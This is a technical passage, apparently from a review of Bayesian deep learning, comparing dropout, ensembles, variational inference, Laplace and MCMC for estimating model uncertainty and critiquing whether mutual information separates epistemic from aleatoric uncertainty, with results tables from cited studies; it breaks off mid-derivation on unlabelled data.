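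Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, measured how much dropout settings matter. They trained networks to predict which of six proteins binds to a stretch of DNA, then varied the dropout at test time. The table gives the median standard deviation (SD) of the predicted class's probability over 100 passes. The last column shows how much the SD rose for two classes when the researchers swapped half of those classes' training labels.

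| Dropout at test time | Accuracy | Median SD | Inputs with zero SD | Rise after label swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, 0.25 | 95.0% | 0.000018 | 9.6% | 11.5 doublings |
| Last layer, 0.5 | 95.0% | 0.00018 | 2.0% | 9.4 doublings |
| All layers, 0.25 | 94.9% | 0.0035 | 1.0% | 5.2 doublings |
| All layers, 0.5 | 94.4% | 0.16 | 0% | 0.6 doublings |

The median SD varies by a factor of almost 9,000 between networks with the same weights and nearly the same accuracy. The direction of the effect is more robust, because the SD of the mislabelled classes rose in all five repetitions under every setting.

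Some language models come with dropout disabled. Every pass then gives the same prediction, so the mutual-information estimate is exactly zero. Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026), in *Distilling What Matters*, needed an estimate for such models. They were training small language models to imitate larger ones, and wanted to skip examples on which the large "teacher" was unusually uncertain but the small "student" was not. They switched on all the dropout layers and set the rate in the attention layers to 0.1.

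To check that this gave a usable signal, they ran 500 text sequences through two teachers, three times each. The average estimate was 0.049 for GPT2-XL and 0.152 for OPT-2.7B, and no sequence scored zero. This rules out a constant estimate, but almost any network would pass the test, because removing units nearly always changes its predictions. With the same weights and training data, the estimate is zero without dropout and positive with it, so its size depends on the chosen dropout rate. If a model was never trained with dropout, the estimate may mostly reflect how sensitive its predictions are to having units removed.

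Sengupta and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing each model's score with that model's own earlier scores, so that only the ranking matters. Three extra passes per example lengthened training by 42% on instruction-following data and by about 170% on code.

The usual reply to the objection about dropout rates is to choose the rate more carefully. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) found that a rate of 0.1 worked best for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but performed badly for a network trained on the much larger ImageNet, where the researchers used 0.05. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) interprets dropout as roughly imitating training on different samples of the data, and recommends tuning the rate to the size and complexity of the dataset. *Rate-In* (2024) adapts the rates at test time, on the grounds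 that some inputs and layers need more noise than others.

Concrete Dropout learns the dropout rates during training, so they can fall as data accumulate, which in principle answers the objection. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) criticizes the method for learning only one rate per layer and no distribution for the individual weights.

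Tuning the rate by accuracy or likelihood also fails to account for how much the models disagree, because both measures depend only on the averaged prediction. The tuned rate can therefore give good predictions but a poor estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Researchers also disagree about whether dropout is Bayesian at all. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), a tutorial, notes that dropout gives users no way to specify a prior. It also cites researchers who reject the Bayesian label because dropout's distribution fails to converge to the true posterior on problems with a known answer.

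### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture, trained separately on the same data with the same procedure. They differ in their starting weights and the order in which they see the examples, both of which are random. An ensemble of ten requires training, storing and running ten networks, but it has the advantage that the networks can reach quite different solutions.

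In the two-weight model, the ring and the spots always occur together, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount. The difference between the weights stays at its random starting value, so the members disagree about the ring-only mushroom almost exactly as much as the posterior does. This match is partly luck, because the starting weights have the same variance as the prior. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pulls all the members to the same solution, so they agree perfectly about the ring-only mushroom even though none of them has seen one. Shared pretraining can also make members agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

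Training each member on a different random resample of the data would not help, because no resample of the 99 mushrooms contains one with only a ring. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer make the general objection that resampling has no mechanism for uncertainty that doesn't come from the observed data. They add a fixed random network to each member's output. The trainable part learns to correct for the random network where there are data, and elsewhere the random networks keep the members' predictions different. In the two-weight model with weight decay, this would bring the ring-only variance back to about 0.5.

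### Ensemble disagreement without a posterior

Jain and Bates justify ensembles in frequentist terms. A frequentist treats the true parameters as fixed and asks how much the fitted model would change with a different sample of training data. The bootstrap approximates this by repeatedly giving the training examples random weights and refitting the model. Jain and Bates apply the usual mutual-information formula to the refitted models. They prove that the ratio of the result to the Bayesian mutual information approaches 1 as data accumulate, under conditions similar to those of their $1/n$ theorem. In a simulation with a two-parameter logistic regression, the two values were nearly the same.

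A refitted network depends on the reweighted dataset $\mathcal{D}'$ and on the random seed $s$, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The bootstrap estimate splits accordingly:

$$\underbrace{H\big[\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}',s}\,p\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}'}H\big[\mathbb{E}_{s}\,p\big]}_{\text{resampling}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}'}\Big[H\big[\mathbb{E}_{s}\,p\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s}H[p]\Big]}_{\text{seeds}}.$$

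A deep ensemble measures the second part, except that it uses the original data. To compare the parts, Jain and Bates trained one ensemble on the original data and one on each reweighted version. With ten versions and ten seeds per ensemble, this takes 110 networks. The ratios in the table are slopes of lines fitted across the test examples.

| Task | Resampling relative to seeds | Ensemble relative to seeds | Rank correlation, ensemble and seeds |
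|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News topics | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The seeds contributed more than the resampling in every task, and the ensemble captured most of the seeds' contribution. The resampling ratios are probably still too high, because an average over a few seeds retains some seed noise, which the calculation attributes to resampling. By the variance approximation, this noise adds about 0.1 to the ratio with ten seeds and 0.25 with the four used for ImageNet. The corrected ratios would be roughly 0.11 for CIFAR-10 and 0.25 for ImageNet.

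The theorem supports ensembles less than these results might suggest. It assumes that training finds the single best parameter setting for each dataset. If that were true, the seed would hardly matter, and nearly all the disagreement would come from resampling. In the experiments, most of the disagreement came from the seed. Ensembles therefore capture the larger part of the bootstrap estimate, but the theorem doesn't explain that part.

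Jain and Bates also suggest that a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than additional data would. A larger ensemble would make the averaged prediction depend less on the seeds, but its members would disagree as much as before, so the mutual-information estimate would not fall.

In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, Jain and Bates compared dropout with a shortcut that predicts how reweighting the data would change one trained network. The two methods' estimates were correlated, but dropout's were about ten times as large. Jain and Bates suspect the shortcut misses the effect of the seeds. But dropout also starts from a single trained network, so the dropout rate could explain the gap equally well.

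### Variational inference

Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and trains a member of it, $q(\theta)$, to be as close as possible to the posterior. The usual choice is an independent Gaussian (bell curve) for each weight, known as the mean-field approximation. Training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

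The first term measures how badly the sampled weights fit the data, and the second measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior. Minimising their sum is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence of $q$ from the posterior. Only the first term grows with the number of examples, so the Gaussians become narrower as data accumulate.

Every weight is random, but its distribution must be Gaussian and independent of the other weights. These networks have twice as many parameters as ordinary ones and are harder to train. Saran and colleagues allowed their variational networks up to 1,000 passes through the training data, compared with 50 for most of the others. In one of five repetitions on sequences that can bind several proteins, accuracy reached only 65%, against 92–95% in the other four.

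Assuming that weights are independent can make the variance much too small when the data determine only combinations of weights. In the two-weight model, the weights have a posterior correlation of −0.99, because if one is higher the other must be lower. Independent Gaussians can't represent this correlation, so both have to be narrow to keep the sum close to its known value. The ring-only mushroom then gets a variance of 0.010, which is one-fiftieth of the correct value and half the variance of the familiar mushroom.

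The approach can still be useful. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) combined uncertain weights with extra random variables that represent complicated noise. It used the epistemic part of the uncertainty to find informative examples for active learning, even where the noise varied between inputs or had two peaks.

### The Laplace approximation

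The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network with parameters $\hat\theta$ and measures how sharply the loss rises around them. The approximate posterior is a Gaussian centred on $\hat\theta$ with covariance $H^{-1}$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at $\hat\theta$, including the prior's contribution. Parameters sampled from this Gaussian spread out in directions where the loss is nearly flat, because the data constrain them only weakly there.

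The method requires no second training run, but $H$ has an entry for every pair of weights, so a million weights give a trillion entries. Keeping only the diagonal makes $H$ much smaller, though in the two-weight model it produces the same error as mean-field variational inference. Another option is to freeze all the weights except those in the last layer. With 512 features and ten classes, that layer has 5,130 parameters and $H$ has about 26 million entries, which is manageable.

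Even the full version describes only the region around one solution. The last-layer version also treats the learned features as certain. If the frozen layers give a poisonous species the same features as an edible one, every sampled model will classify it as edible.

In *BALD-SAM*, Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2026) used a diagonal Laplace approximation for the last layer of a small network attached to the Segment Anything Model, which outlines an object in an image after a user clicks on it. They froze the large model and placed each new click where mutual information was highest. On five sets of medical images, this gave the best final outlines of any automatic strategy they compared. They also built two versions with dropout, one that added it only after training and one that also used it during training. The results support using last-layer samples to choose where to click, but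 those samples don't capture uncertainty about the large model's weights.

### Markov chain sampling

Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from one parameter setting and repeatedly proposes a small random change. If the new setting has a higher posterior probability, the chain moves there. If not, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old one, and otherwise stays put. The ratio depends only on $p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)$ for the two settings, so the method doesn't require the posterior's normalising constant. Over a long enough run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

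In theory, this is the most faithful of the methods because it fixes only the type of model and the prior. It also requires the most computation. In its basic form, each step evaluates the entire training set, and consecutive settings are so similar that it may take many steps to get one effectively new sample. If poor settings separate a chain's starting point from other good solutions, the chain can also stay near that point for a run of realistic length, and its samples then miss the disagreement between those solutions. Researchers often use such chains as a reference for small models, as Jain and Bates did for their logistic regression.

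### Do different samplers flag the same inputs?

Saran and colleagues compared dropout, ensembles of ten networks, and mean-field variational inference on simulated DNA sequences, real RNA sequences, and gene-expression data from four types of bone-marrow cell. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for no association, and −1 for opposite orders.

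The choice of formula made little difference to how inputs were ranked. The rankings by mutual information and by standard deviation had a tau of 0.86 to 0.98 for ensembles and variational inference, and 0.85 to 0.98 for dropout. Without ties, a tau of 0.86 means that the two scores put 93% of pairs in the same order. This agreement is expected if mutual information depends mostly on the variance of the predictions.

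Changing the sampler mattered much more. On sequences with a single label, the median tau between samplers was 0.51 to 0.78. On the cell data with equal class sizes, dropout had a tau of 0.12 with variational inference and −0.12 with ensembles. Any two samplers shared 71 to 80 of their 100 most uncertain sequences for each protein in the clean simulated data, but only 42 to 58 for the two mislabelled proteins.

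In the cell data, the variational method misclassified 11% of the tenth of cells with the highest scores, compared with 1.2% of all test cells. Dropout misclassified 6% of its most uncertain tenth and 1% of all test cells. The ensemble misclassified 0.6% of its most uncertain tenth, less than its overall error rate of 1.1%, and 93% of the cells in that tenth were of a single type. The ensemble members assigned different probabilities to many cells that they all classified correctly, so their averaged predictions had a mean confidence of 75% despite an accuracy of 99%.

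The cell data also show how the samplers respond to the amount of data. The researchers cut the training examples of one type, erythroblasts, from 2,673 to 587, while the number of examples of the other types grew. For cells that the networks classified as erythroblasts, the median SD rose almost fiftyfold with variational inference and a little more than twofold with the ensemble, but did not rise with dropout. Yet on the RNA data, when one protein had ten times as many examples, dropout's SD for that protein fell about fifteenfold. Dropout can therefore respond to the amount of data, but whether it does seems to depend on the task and the network.

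The samplers produced more similar results on clearly unusual inputs. When Saran and colleagues gave coronavirus sequences to networks trained on human RNA, the scores separated viral from human sequences with an AUROC of 0.89 for dropout, 0.87 for variational inference and 0.84 for ensembles.

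## Does mutual information separate ignorance from noise?

Even with perfect samples from the posterior, mutual information might not measure ignorance, and average entropy might not measure noise. Average entropy often includes uncertainty that more data would remove, which is a strong argument against using it to measure noise. Mutual information does better in several tests, but it is closer to a measure of disagreement among models than of ignorance.

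### Ignorance and conflict

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, listed properties that measures of uncertainty should have. No measure should be negative. With two classes, the sampled models represent a belief about the true probability of a positive label. Epistemic uncertainty should be zero if that belief is concentrated on one probability, and highest if every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. It should grow when the belief spreads out around the same mean, and stay the same when the belief shifts without changing shape. Aleatoric uncertainty should grow when the belief shifts towards 50/50.

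The table applies the usual formulas to several beliefs, including some of Wimmer and colleagues' own examples. All values are in nats.

| Belief about the probability | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.693 | 0.666 | 0.027 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Either 0 or 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
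| Anywhere from 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.647 | 0.617 | 0.030 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.453 | 0.047 |

Complete ignorance about a probability is usually represented by a uniform distribution from 0 to 1. The mutual information of this distribution is only 0.193 nats, well below its average entropy. Mutual information is highest for the belief that the probability is equally likely to be 0 or 1, even though someone who believes this already knows that the outcome isn't random. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information is "more a measure of divergence or conflict than of ignorance".

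They accept that the numbers are mathematically correct, and the numbers do make sense as a forecast of how much the model would learn from one label. If the probability must be either 0 or 1, a single label reveals which, but if it could be anything in between, a single label leaves most of the question open. So this objection matters little for choosing the next example to label, but more for judging whether an input is beyond what the model has learned.

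Mutual information also changes when a belief shifts without changing shape, as the three ranges of width 0.4 show. Wimmer and colleagues count this as a fault, but it happens because telling two probabilities apart takes fewer labels when they are close to 0 or 1. Their example also overstates the effect, giving 0.08 bits for the range from 0.45 to 0.85. The formula gives 0.043 bits (0.030 nats), barely more than for the range from 0.3 to 0.7.

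They also seem to be mistaken in claiming that mutual information can fail to grow when a belief spreads out around the same mean. Spreading the belief leaves the predictive entropy unchanged and lowers the average entropy, because entropy is concave, so mutual information has to rise. Their example doesn't test this because it moves the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, and even there mutual information rises from 0.168 to 0.193 nats.

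Predictive entropy fails that test, since it is 0.693 nats for all four beliefs centred on 0.5. Whether this is a problem depends on what "total uncertainty" should mean. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that the next label is equally hard to predict under all four beliefs, but they find it odd that a measure of total uncertainty does not change with the amount of uncertainty about the probability itself.

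### The ceiling on the epistemic part

Predictive entropy cannot exceed $\log K$ for $K$ classes, and the two parts have to add up to it, so

$$\text{mutual information} \;\le\; \log K - \text{average entropy}.$$

With two classes and an average entropy of 0.6 nats, mutual information can be at most 0.093 nats. When the average entropy reaches its maximum, mutual information must be zero. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) regard this as a major limitation in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They illustrate it with a small dropout network trained on two classes that are well separated on the left of a plane and overlap on the right. Mutual information was high beyond the training data on the left, as it should be, but stayed low beyond the data on the right, even though the network had not been trained on any examples there either.

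Wimmer and colleagues argue that before a model has seen any data, both its total and its epistemic uncertainty should be at their maximum. If the two measures have the same maximum, the aleatoric part must be zero at that point, even if the labels are noisy. They infer that no additive split on a common scale can be ideal, and that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the noise.

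The ceiling has some justification. Average entropy reaches its maximum only if every sampled model predicts the uniform distribution, in which case the models don't disagree, and variance and pairwise divergence would be zero too. That is the right result in a region with plenty of noisy data. The problem in de Jong and colleagues' empty region is that the sampled networks all extended the overlap on the right into places where they had no data. A better formula wouldn't fix that, but sampling networks that extrapolate in more varied ways might.

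Wimmer and colleagues' argument also depends on the premise that complete ignorance means maximal epistemic uncertainty. But if a model allows for noisy labels, there is no reason to expect data to remove all the uncertainty it had before seeing any. Someone who rejects the premise for this reason can keep the additive split.

### A forecast without a guarantee

Bickford Smith and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even when the samples are perfect. They define reducible uncertainty as the amount by which a model's predictive uncertainty would actually fall with unlimited further data. This amount depends on how the model learns, how the data are gathered, and which loss is used to score predictions (uncertainty is entropy under logarithmic loss and variance under squared loss). It can also be negative, because a model that starts out too confident may become less certain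 as it sees more data.

Mutual information estimates how far predictive entropy would fall with unlimited data. Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that, if unlimited data would single out one parameter setting, the average entropy is a Bayes estimator of the predictive entropy that would remain. A Bayes estimator is the guess with the lowest expected error, here squared error, under the model's current beliefs. Mutual information is the current predictive entropy minus the average entropy, so it is a Bayes estimator of the long-run reduction. The estimate can be inaccurate, because the model's beliefs may be far from the truth.

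Mutual information can differ greatly from the amount by which more data actually reduces predictive entropy. For example, someone who considers every probability of heads equally likely expects unlimited tosses of a coin to lower the predictive entropy from 0.693 nats to 0.5 on average. The mutual information is the difference, 0.193 nats. The actual reduction will be 0 if the coin is fair and 0.693 nats if it has two heads.

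Bickford Smith and colleagues also prove that mutual information estimates how much the next label will reduce uncertainty about the parameters, on average, when that label is drawn from the real world rather than from the model's predictions. Suppose the coin is fair and the first toss comes up heads. The model now gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, and the mutual information is 0.137 nats. In the long run, the predictive entropy will rise from 0.637 to 0.693, a reduction of −0.057, so mutual information is off by 0.193 as an estimate of the long-run reduction. But the next toss will reduce the entropy of the belief about the coin by 0.085 on average, and mutual information is off by only 0.051 as an estimate of that reduction.

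The simulations used a fair coin and draws from a normal distribution, with exact Bayesian updating and between 1 and 1,000 observations. Averaged over 50 repeats, mutual information was closer to the true one-step gain than to the long-run reduction in uncertainty, and the errors shrank as data accumulated. The paper does not claim that this holds in general.

This would help explain why BALD can choose useful labels even when it is a poor estimate of reducible uncertainty. Active learning picks one label or a small batch at a time, so the relevant quantity is how much the model would learn from the next label. BALD also only needs to rank the candidates, which it can do even if all its estimates are wrong. The explanation is plausible, but the simulations don't test it directly because they don't involve choosing between inputs.

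### Noise that disappears with more data

If average entropy measured noise, it shouldn't depend much on the size of the training set. Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth (2024), in *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning*, tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A good network can classify nearly all the digits correctly and confidently, so there is little real noise. They trained a small network with 10 labelled digits, one per class, and again with 10,000, and computed both parts of the uncertainty on the test images. They used four methods: an ensemble of ten networks, dropout at a rate of 0.5, mean-field variational inference and a diagonal Laplace approximation.

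Total uncertainty was high on many test images with 10 labels and much lower with 10,000, so most of it had been reducible. But the formula had classed much of it as irreducible for the ensemble, dropout and variational inference. With the Laplace approximation, by contrast, average entropy rose on many test images when there was more data.

This is probably because a single network trained on ten example digits can give uncertain predictions. If each of ten networks gives a digit a 40% chance of being a 4 and a 40% chance of being a 9, they don't disagree, and the formula counts all their uncertainty as noise. The mutual information is then too low, given that the networks were trained on hardly any fours or nines.

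Wimmer and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on between 1% and 100% of the available images. They used ensembles of ten networks and Laplace approximations with ten samples. The values below are averages over the test images, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

| Images | Method | Training data | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 1% | 0.710 | 0.232 |
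| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 2% | 0.443 | 0.332 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 100% | 0.048 | 0.071 |
| CIFAR-10 | Laplace | 1% | 0.636 | 0.214 |
| CIFAR-10 | Laplace | 100% | 0.046 | 0.028 |
| MNIST | Ensemble | 1% | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| MNIST | Ensemble | 100% | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| MNIST | Laplace | 1% | 0.009 | 0.766 |
| MNIST | Laplace | 100% | 0.022 | 0.072 |

In three of the four cases, the supposedly irreducible part of the uncertainty fell by a factor of 8 to 15. Mutual information fell from the smallest to the largest training set in all four cases, though for the CIFAR-10 ensemble it first rose when the data doubled from 1% to 2%. The choice of sampler again made a large difference, and with 1% of MNIST, the Laplace approximation had 44 times the mutual information of the ensemble.

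In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, De Jong and colleagues usually found the opposite, that average entropy rose with more data. The length of training probably explains much of the conflict. On toy data, they found that networks trained for a fixed number of passes underfit when there were few examples and gave low-confidence predictions, which raised the average entropy. In their main experiments they therefore trained for more passes when there was less data. Many passes over a few examples tend to make networks overconfident, which lowers the average entropy.

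Something similar happens with exact Bayesian inference, where the average entropy starts at the value implied by the prior and moves up or down towards the true value. With a uniform prior on a coin's probability of heads, it starts at 0.5 nats, which is too low if the coin is fair and too high if it has two heads. With a prior concentrated near 0 and 1 (a beta distribution with both parameters at 0.1), the average entropy starts at 0.135 nats and the mutual information at 0.558. Such a prior would suit MNIST, and most of the initial uncertainty would then count as epistemic. But it is hard to express this expectation through a prior on a neural network's weights.

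### Are correlated estimates a sign of failure?

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, tested whether average entropy and mutual information vary separately from input to input, as one might expect if they measure different things. This large benchmark covered twelve methods that produce a distribution over predictions, including ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation. The rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods on ImageNet and at least 0.88 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that the decomposition doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

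De Jong and colleagues reply that such a correlation proves nothing by itself. Let $U_a$ and $U_e$ be the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and suppose we had ideal estimates $u_a = \alpha U_a + \varepsilon_a$ and $u_e = \beta U_e + \varepsilon_e$, with positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and independent errors. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u_a, u_e) = \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(U_a, U_e).$$

If noisier inputs also tend to have higher epistemic uncertainty, accurate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty must be correlated. Two estimates that both measured total uncertainty would be correlated too, so correlation alone can't show whether the estimates separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

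The algebra is right, but it doesn't show that correlations of 0.78 or more are harmless. Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated the objection, noting that ambiguous images are underrepresented in ImageNet, so the models should know less about them. To find out how much correlation this makes unavoidable, they measured the rank correlation between disagreement among human annotators and an epistemic estimate from a related decomposition. It was at most 0.45, far below 0.78.

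That comparison probably understates how much of the correlation is unavoidable. The annotators' votes and the models' epistemic estimates are both noisy measures of the true quantities, and such noise tends to weaken correlations, so the true correlation could be well above 0.45. De Jong and colleagues go beyond their theorem when they describe a high correlation on ImageNet as a sign of a well-calibrated model, because the theorem does not determine how high the correlation should be.

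It is more informative to compare each estimate with something outside the model. When Mucsányi and colleagues used the estimates to tell ordinary ImageNet photographs from corrupted ones, average entropy almost always did better than mutual information. Mutual information was surprisingly good at predicting where human annotators disagree. De Jong and colleagues object to testing with corrupted images because a blurred photograph may really be more ambiguous. They instead left one class out of training and checked whether each estimate was higher for images of that class. For ensembles, the AUROC averaged over four datasets was 0.743 for average entropy and 0.741 for mutual information. For dropout, it was 0.717 and 0.649. Average entropy thus detects unfamiliar inputs at least as well as mutual information does, even though it is supposed to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

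Mucsányi and colleagues got much less correlated estimates, with a rank correlation of 0.15, by using a different method for each uncertainty. They measured epistemic uncertainty by how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes (the Mahalanobis method), and aleatoric uncertainty by the entropy of an ordinary network's predictions. But the Mahalanobis method had an unusual advantage at detecting corrupted images, because its developers' procedure includes training on examples of them. This advantage over other methods disappeared when the corruption became more severe.

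### Changing one kind of uncertainty at a time

Nobody can observe the true uncertainties directly, so de Jong and colleagues tried to change them one at a time. The first experiment trained on seven shares of the data, from 1% to 100%. More data should lower the epistemic estimate without changing the aleatoric one. The second experiment kept the images but randomly swapped the labels of 0% to 100% of them, in steps of ten percentage points. This should raise only the aleatoric estimate.

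They averaged each estimate over the test set and correlated it with the network's error rate, which rises in both experiments. Their Uncertainty Disentanglement Error (UDE) combines four correlations:

$$\mathrm{UDE} = \tfrac{1}{4}\Big(\,|\rho_{\text{noise}}(u_a) - 1| + |\rho_{\text{size}}(u_e) - 1| + |\rho_{\text{size}}(u_a)| + |\rho_{\text{noise}}(u_e)|\,\Big).$$

Here $\rho_{\text{size}}(u_e)$, for example, is the correlation between the epistemic estimate and the error rate as the size of the training set varies. The first two terms measure whether each estimate responds to its own kind of uncertainty, which de Jong and colleagues call consistency. The last two measure whether it avoids responding to the other kind, which they call orthogonality. A perfect pair of estimates scores 0. Using total uncertainty for both estimates would give a score of 0.5 if its correlation with the error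 rate were always 1, because the first two terms would be 0 and the last two would be 1. A score near 0.5 can therefore mean that the estimates don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty at all.

The table gives the UDE for average entropy and mutual information on photographs (CIFAR-10), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), chemical measurements of wine, and brain recordings of people imagining movements. DropConnect is a variant of dropout that switches off weights instead of units. Flipout, used here only in the last layers, is a form of variational inference.

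| Sampler | Photographs | Clothing | Wine | Brain recordings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.295 | 0.294 | 0.645 | 0.608 | 0.460 |
| DropConnect | 0.331 | 0.320 | 0.373 | 0.811 | 0.459 |
| Flipout | 0.312 | 0.354 | 0.337 | 0.448 | 0.363 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.454 | 0.531 | 0.434 |

De Jong and colleagues name ensembles as the best method overall, but Flipout has the lowest average in their results. All four samplers did better with these formulas than with a classification version of Kendall and Gal's variances, which averaged between 0.507 and 0.729.

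Most of the ensemble's error in separating the two uncertainties on CIFAR-10 came from average entropy, its aleatoric estimate. As the training set shrank, mutual information rose almost in step with the error rate, with a correlation of 0.958. Average entropy should have stayed constant, but it fell as the error rate rose, with a correlation of −0.902. In the label-swapping experiment, average entropy followed the error rate closely (0.927) and mutual information only loosely (0.312). Mutual information did worse on other datasets, where its correlation with the error rate under label swapping was 0.561 for clothing, 0.700 for wine and 0.932 for the brain recordings.

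Researchers don't even agree on what should happen when labels become noisier. De Jong and colleagues expect epistemic uncertainty to stay about the same, except at extreme noise levels. Wimmer and colleagues expect it to rise somewhat, because noise makes the relation harder to learn. In the simplest case, both are right, depending on the measure. After $n$ tosses of a coin with probability of heads $p$, the posterior variance is about $p(1-p)/n$, which is largest when $p = 1/2$. Putting it into the variance approximation for mutual information gives

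$$I \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(\frac{1}{2p} + \frac{1}{2(1-p)}\right) = \frac{1}{2n}.$$

With 100 tosses, mutual information is therefore about 0.005 nats whether the coin comes up heads 10% or 50% of the time, while the variance is 0.0009 at 10% and 0.0025 at 50%. So mutual information passes de Jong and colleagues' test here, but variance doesn't. A neural network is much more complicated, but the calculation suggests that a strong response to label noise doesn't come from the formula and may come from how the network is trained or sampled.

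The most favourable result came from ImageNet, with an ensemble of three networks trained from scratch. Mutual information had a correlation of about 0.97 with the error rate when the amount of data varied, and only 0.015 when the label noise varied. The pairwise divergence between models, which Schweighofer and colleagues proposed as an improvement, did much worse in the label-noise test, with a correlation of 0.687. Average entropy again did not stay constant when the amount of data changed (0.947). The total UDE was 0.248.

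Each of these correlations rests on only four points because training on ImageNet is expensive, and de Jong and colleagues ran the experiment once. Four points are very few for showing that two quantities are unrelated. With four pairs of unrelated values drawn from bell curves, every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely. The correlation of 0.015 is encouraging, but it could easily be luck.

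UDE also has two limitations. It uses averages over the whole test set, so a good score doesn't show that the estimates separate the two kinds of uncertainty for a particular image, as de Jong and colleagues acknowledge. It also relies on correlations, which don't measure the size of a change. If mutual information rises from 0.0010 to 0.0011 nats as label noise increases, that can count as complete failure, while a much larger but irregular change may be penalized less.

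The score also depends on settings the practitioner chooses, such as the dropout rate. In a larger CIFAR-10 network with dropout after every convolutional layer, de Jong and colleagues tried rates from 0.1 to 0.9 and got the lowest UDE at 0.6. Accuracy hardly changed up to 0.5, so tuning for accuracy alone would not have found a rate that separates the two estimates well.

### Fine-tuned networks

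Many practitioners start from a network already trained on a large dataset and fine-tune it, meaning they continue training it on their own data. De Jong and colleagues took three copies of a network pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, and compared them with their ensemble trained from scratch.

| Part of the error | Fine-tuned | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy fails to follow label noise | 0.025 | 0.073 |
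| Mutual information fails to follow data size | 0.266 | 0.042 |
| Each estimate follows the other kind of uncertainty (sum of both terms) | 1.889 | 1.214 |
| Total UDE | 0.545 | 0.332 |

The fine-tuned score is slightly worse than 0.5, the score that total uncertainty would get if used for both estimates. Both correlations that should have been zero were above 0.9. Mutual information was also much smaller throughout than in the networks trained from scratch. Its strong correlation with label noise may therefore reflect small changes in an estimate that was already close to zero.

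The size of the gap is uncertain. In their main results, de Jong and colleagues report a UDE of 0.415 for the CIFAR-10 ensemble trained from scratch. Using that figure instead of 0.332 would cut the difference from 0.213 to 0.130. The two ensembles also differed in more than pretraining. The fine-tuned ensemble had three ResNet-18s, which are standard image networks with 18 layers, while the other had ten small networks with three convolutional layers each. All three fine-tuned networks started from the same pretrained weights, which removes one of the main sources of disagreement in an ensemble. A cleaner test would fine-tune networks from several separate pretraining runs and compare them with the same number of ResNet-18s trained from scratch.

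## How can data without labels reduce uncertainty about labels?

Unlabelled data cannot reduce an ordinary Bayesian classifier's uncertainty about labels, because the classifier models how labels depend on inputs but not which inputs occur. A million unlabelled photographs of mushrooms would leave its uncertainty about which ones are poisonous unchanged. Reducing that uncertainty requires an extra assumption that connects how the inputs are distributed to how they are labelled. When the assumption is true, the mutual information falls because the model has gained information about the labels, but it can fall just as far when the assumption is false.

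### The independence argument

Suppose the parameters $\theta$ determine the label probabilities $p(y \mid x, \theta)$, and separate parameters $\mu$ describe how the inputs are distributed, $p(x \mid \mu)$. Suppose also that the prior treats them as independent, so $p(\theta, \mu) = p(\theta)\,p(\mu)$. Write $X$ and $Y$ for the labelled inputs and their labels, and $U$ for the unlabelled inputs. Then

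$$p(\theta, \mu \mid X, Y, U) \propto \big[p(Y \mid X, \theta)\, p(\theta)\big]\,\big[p(X, U \mid \mu)\, p(\mu)\big],$$

$$p(\theta \mid X, Y, U) \propto p(Y \mid X, \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

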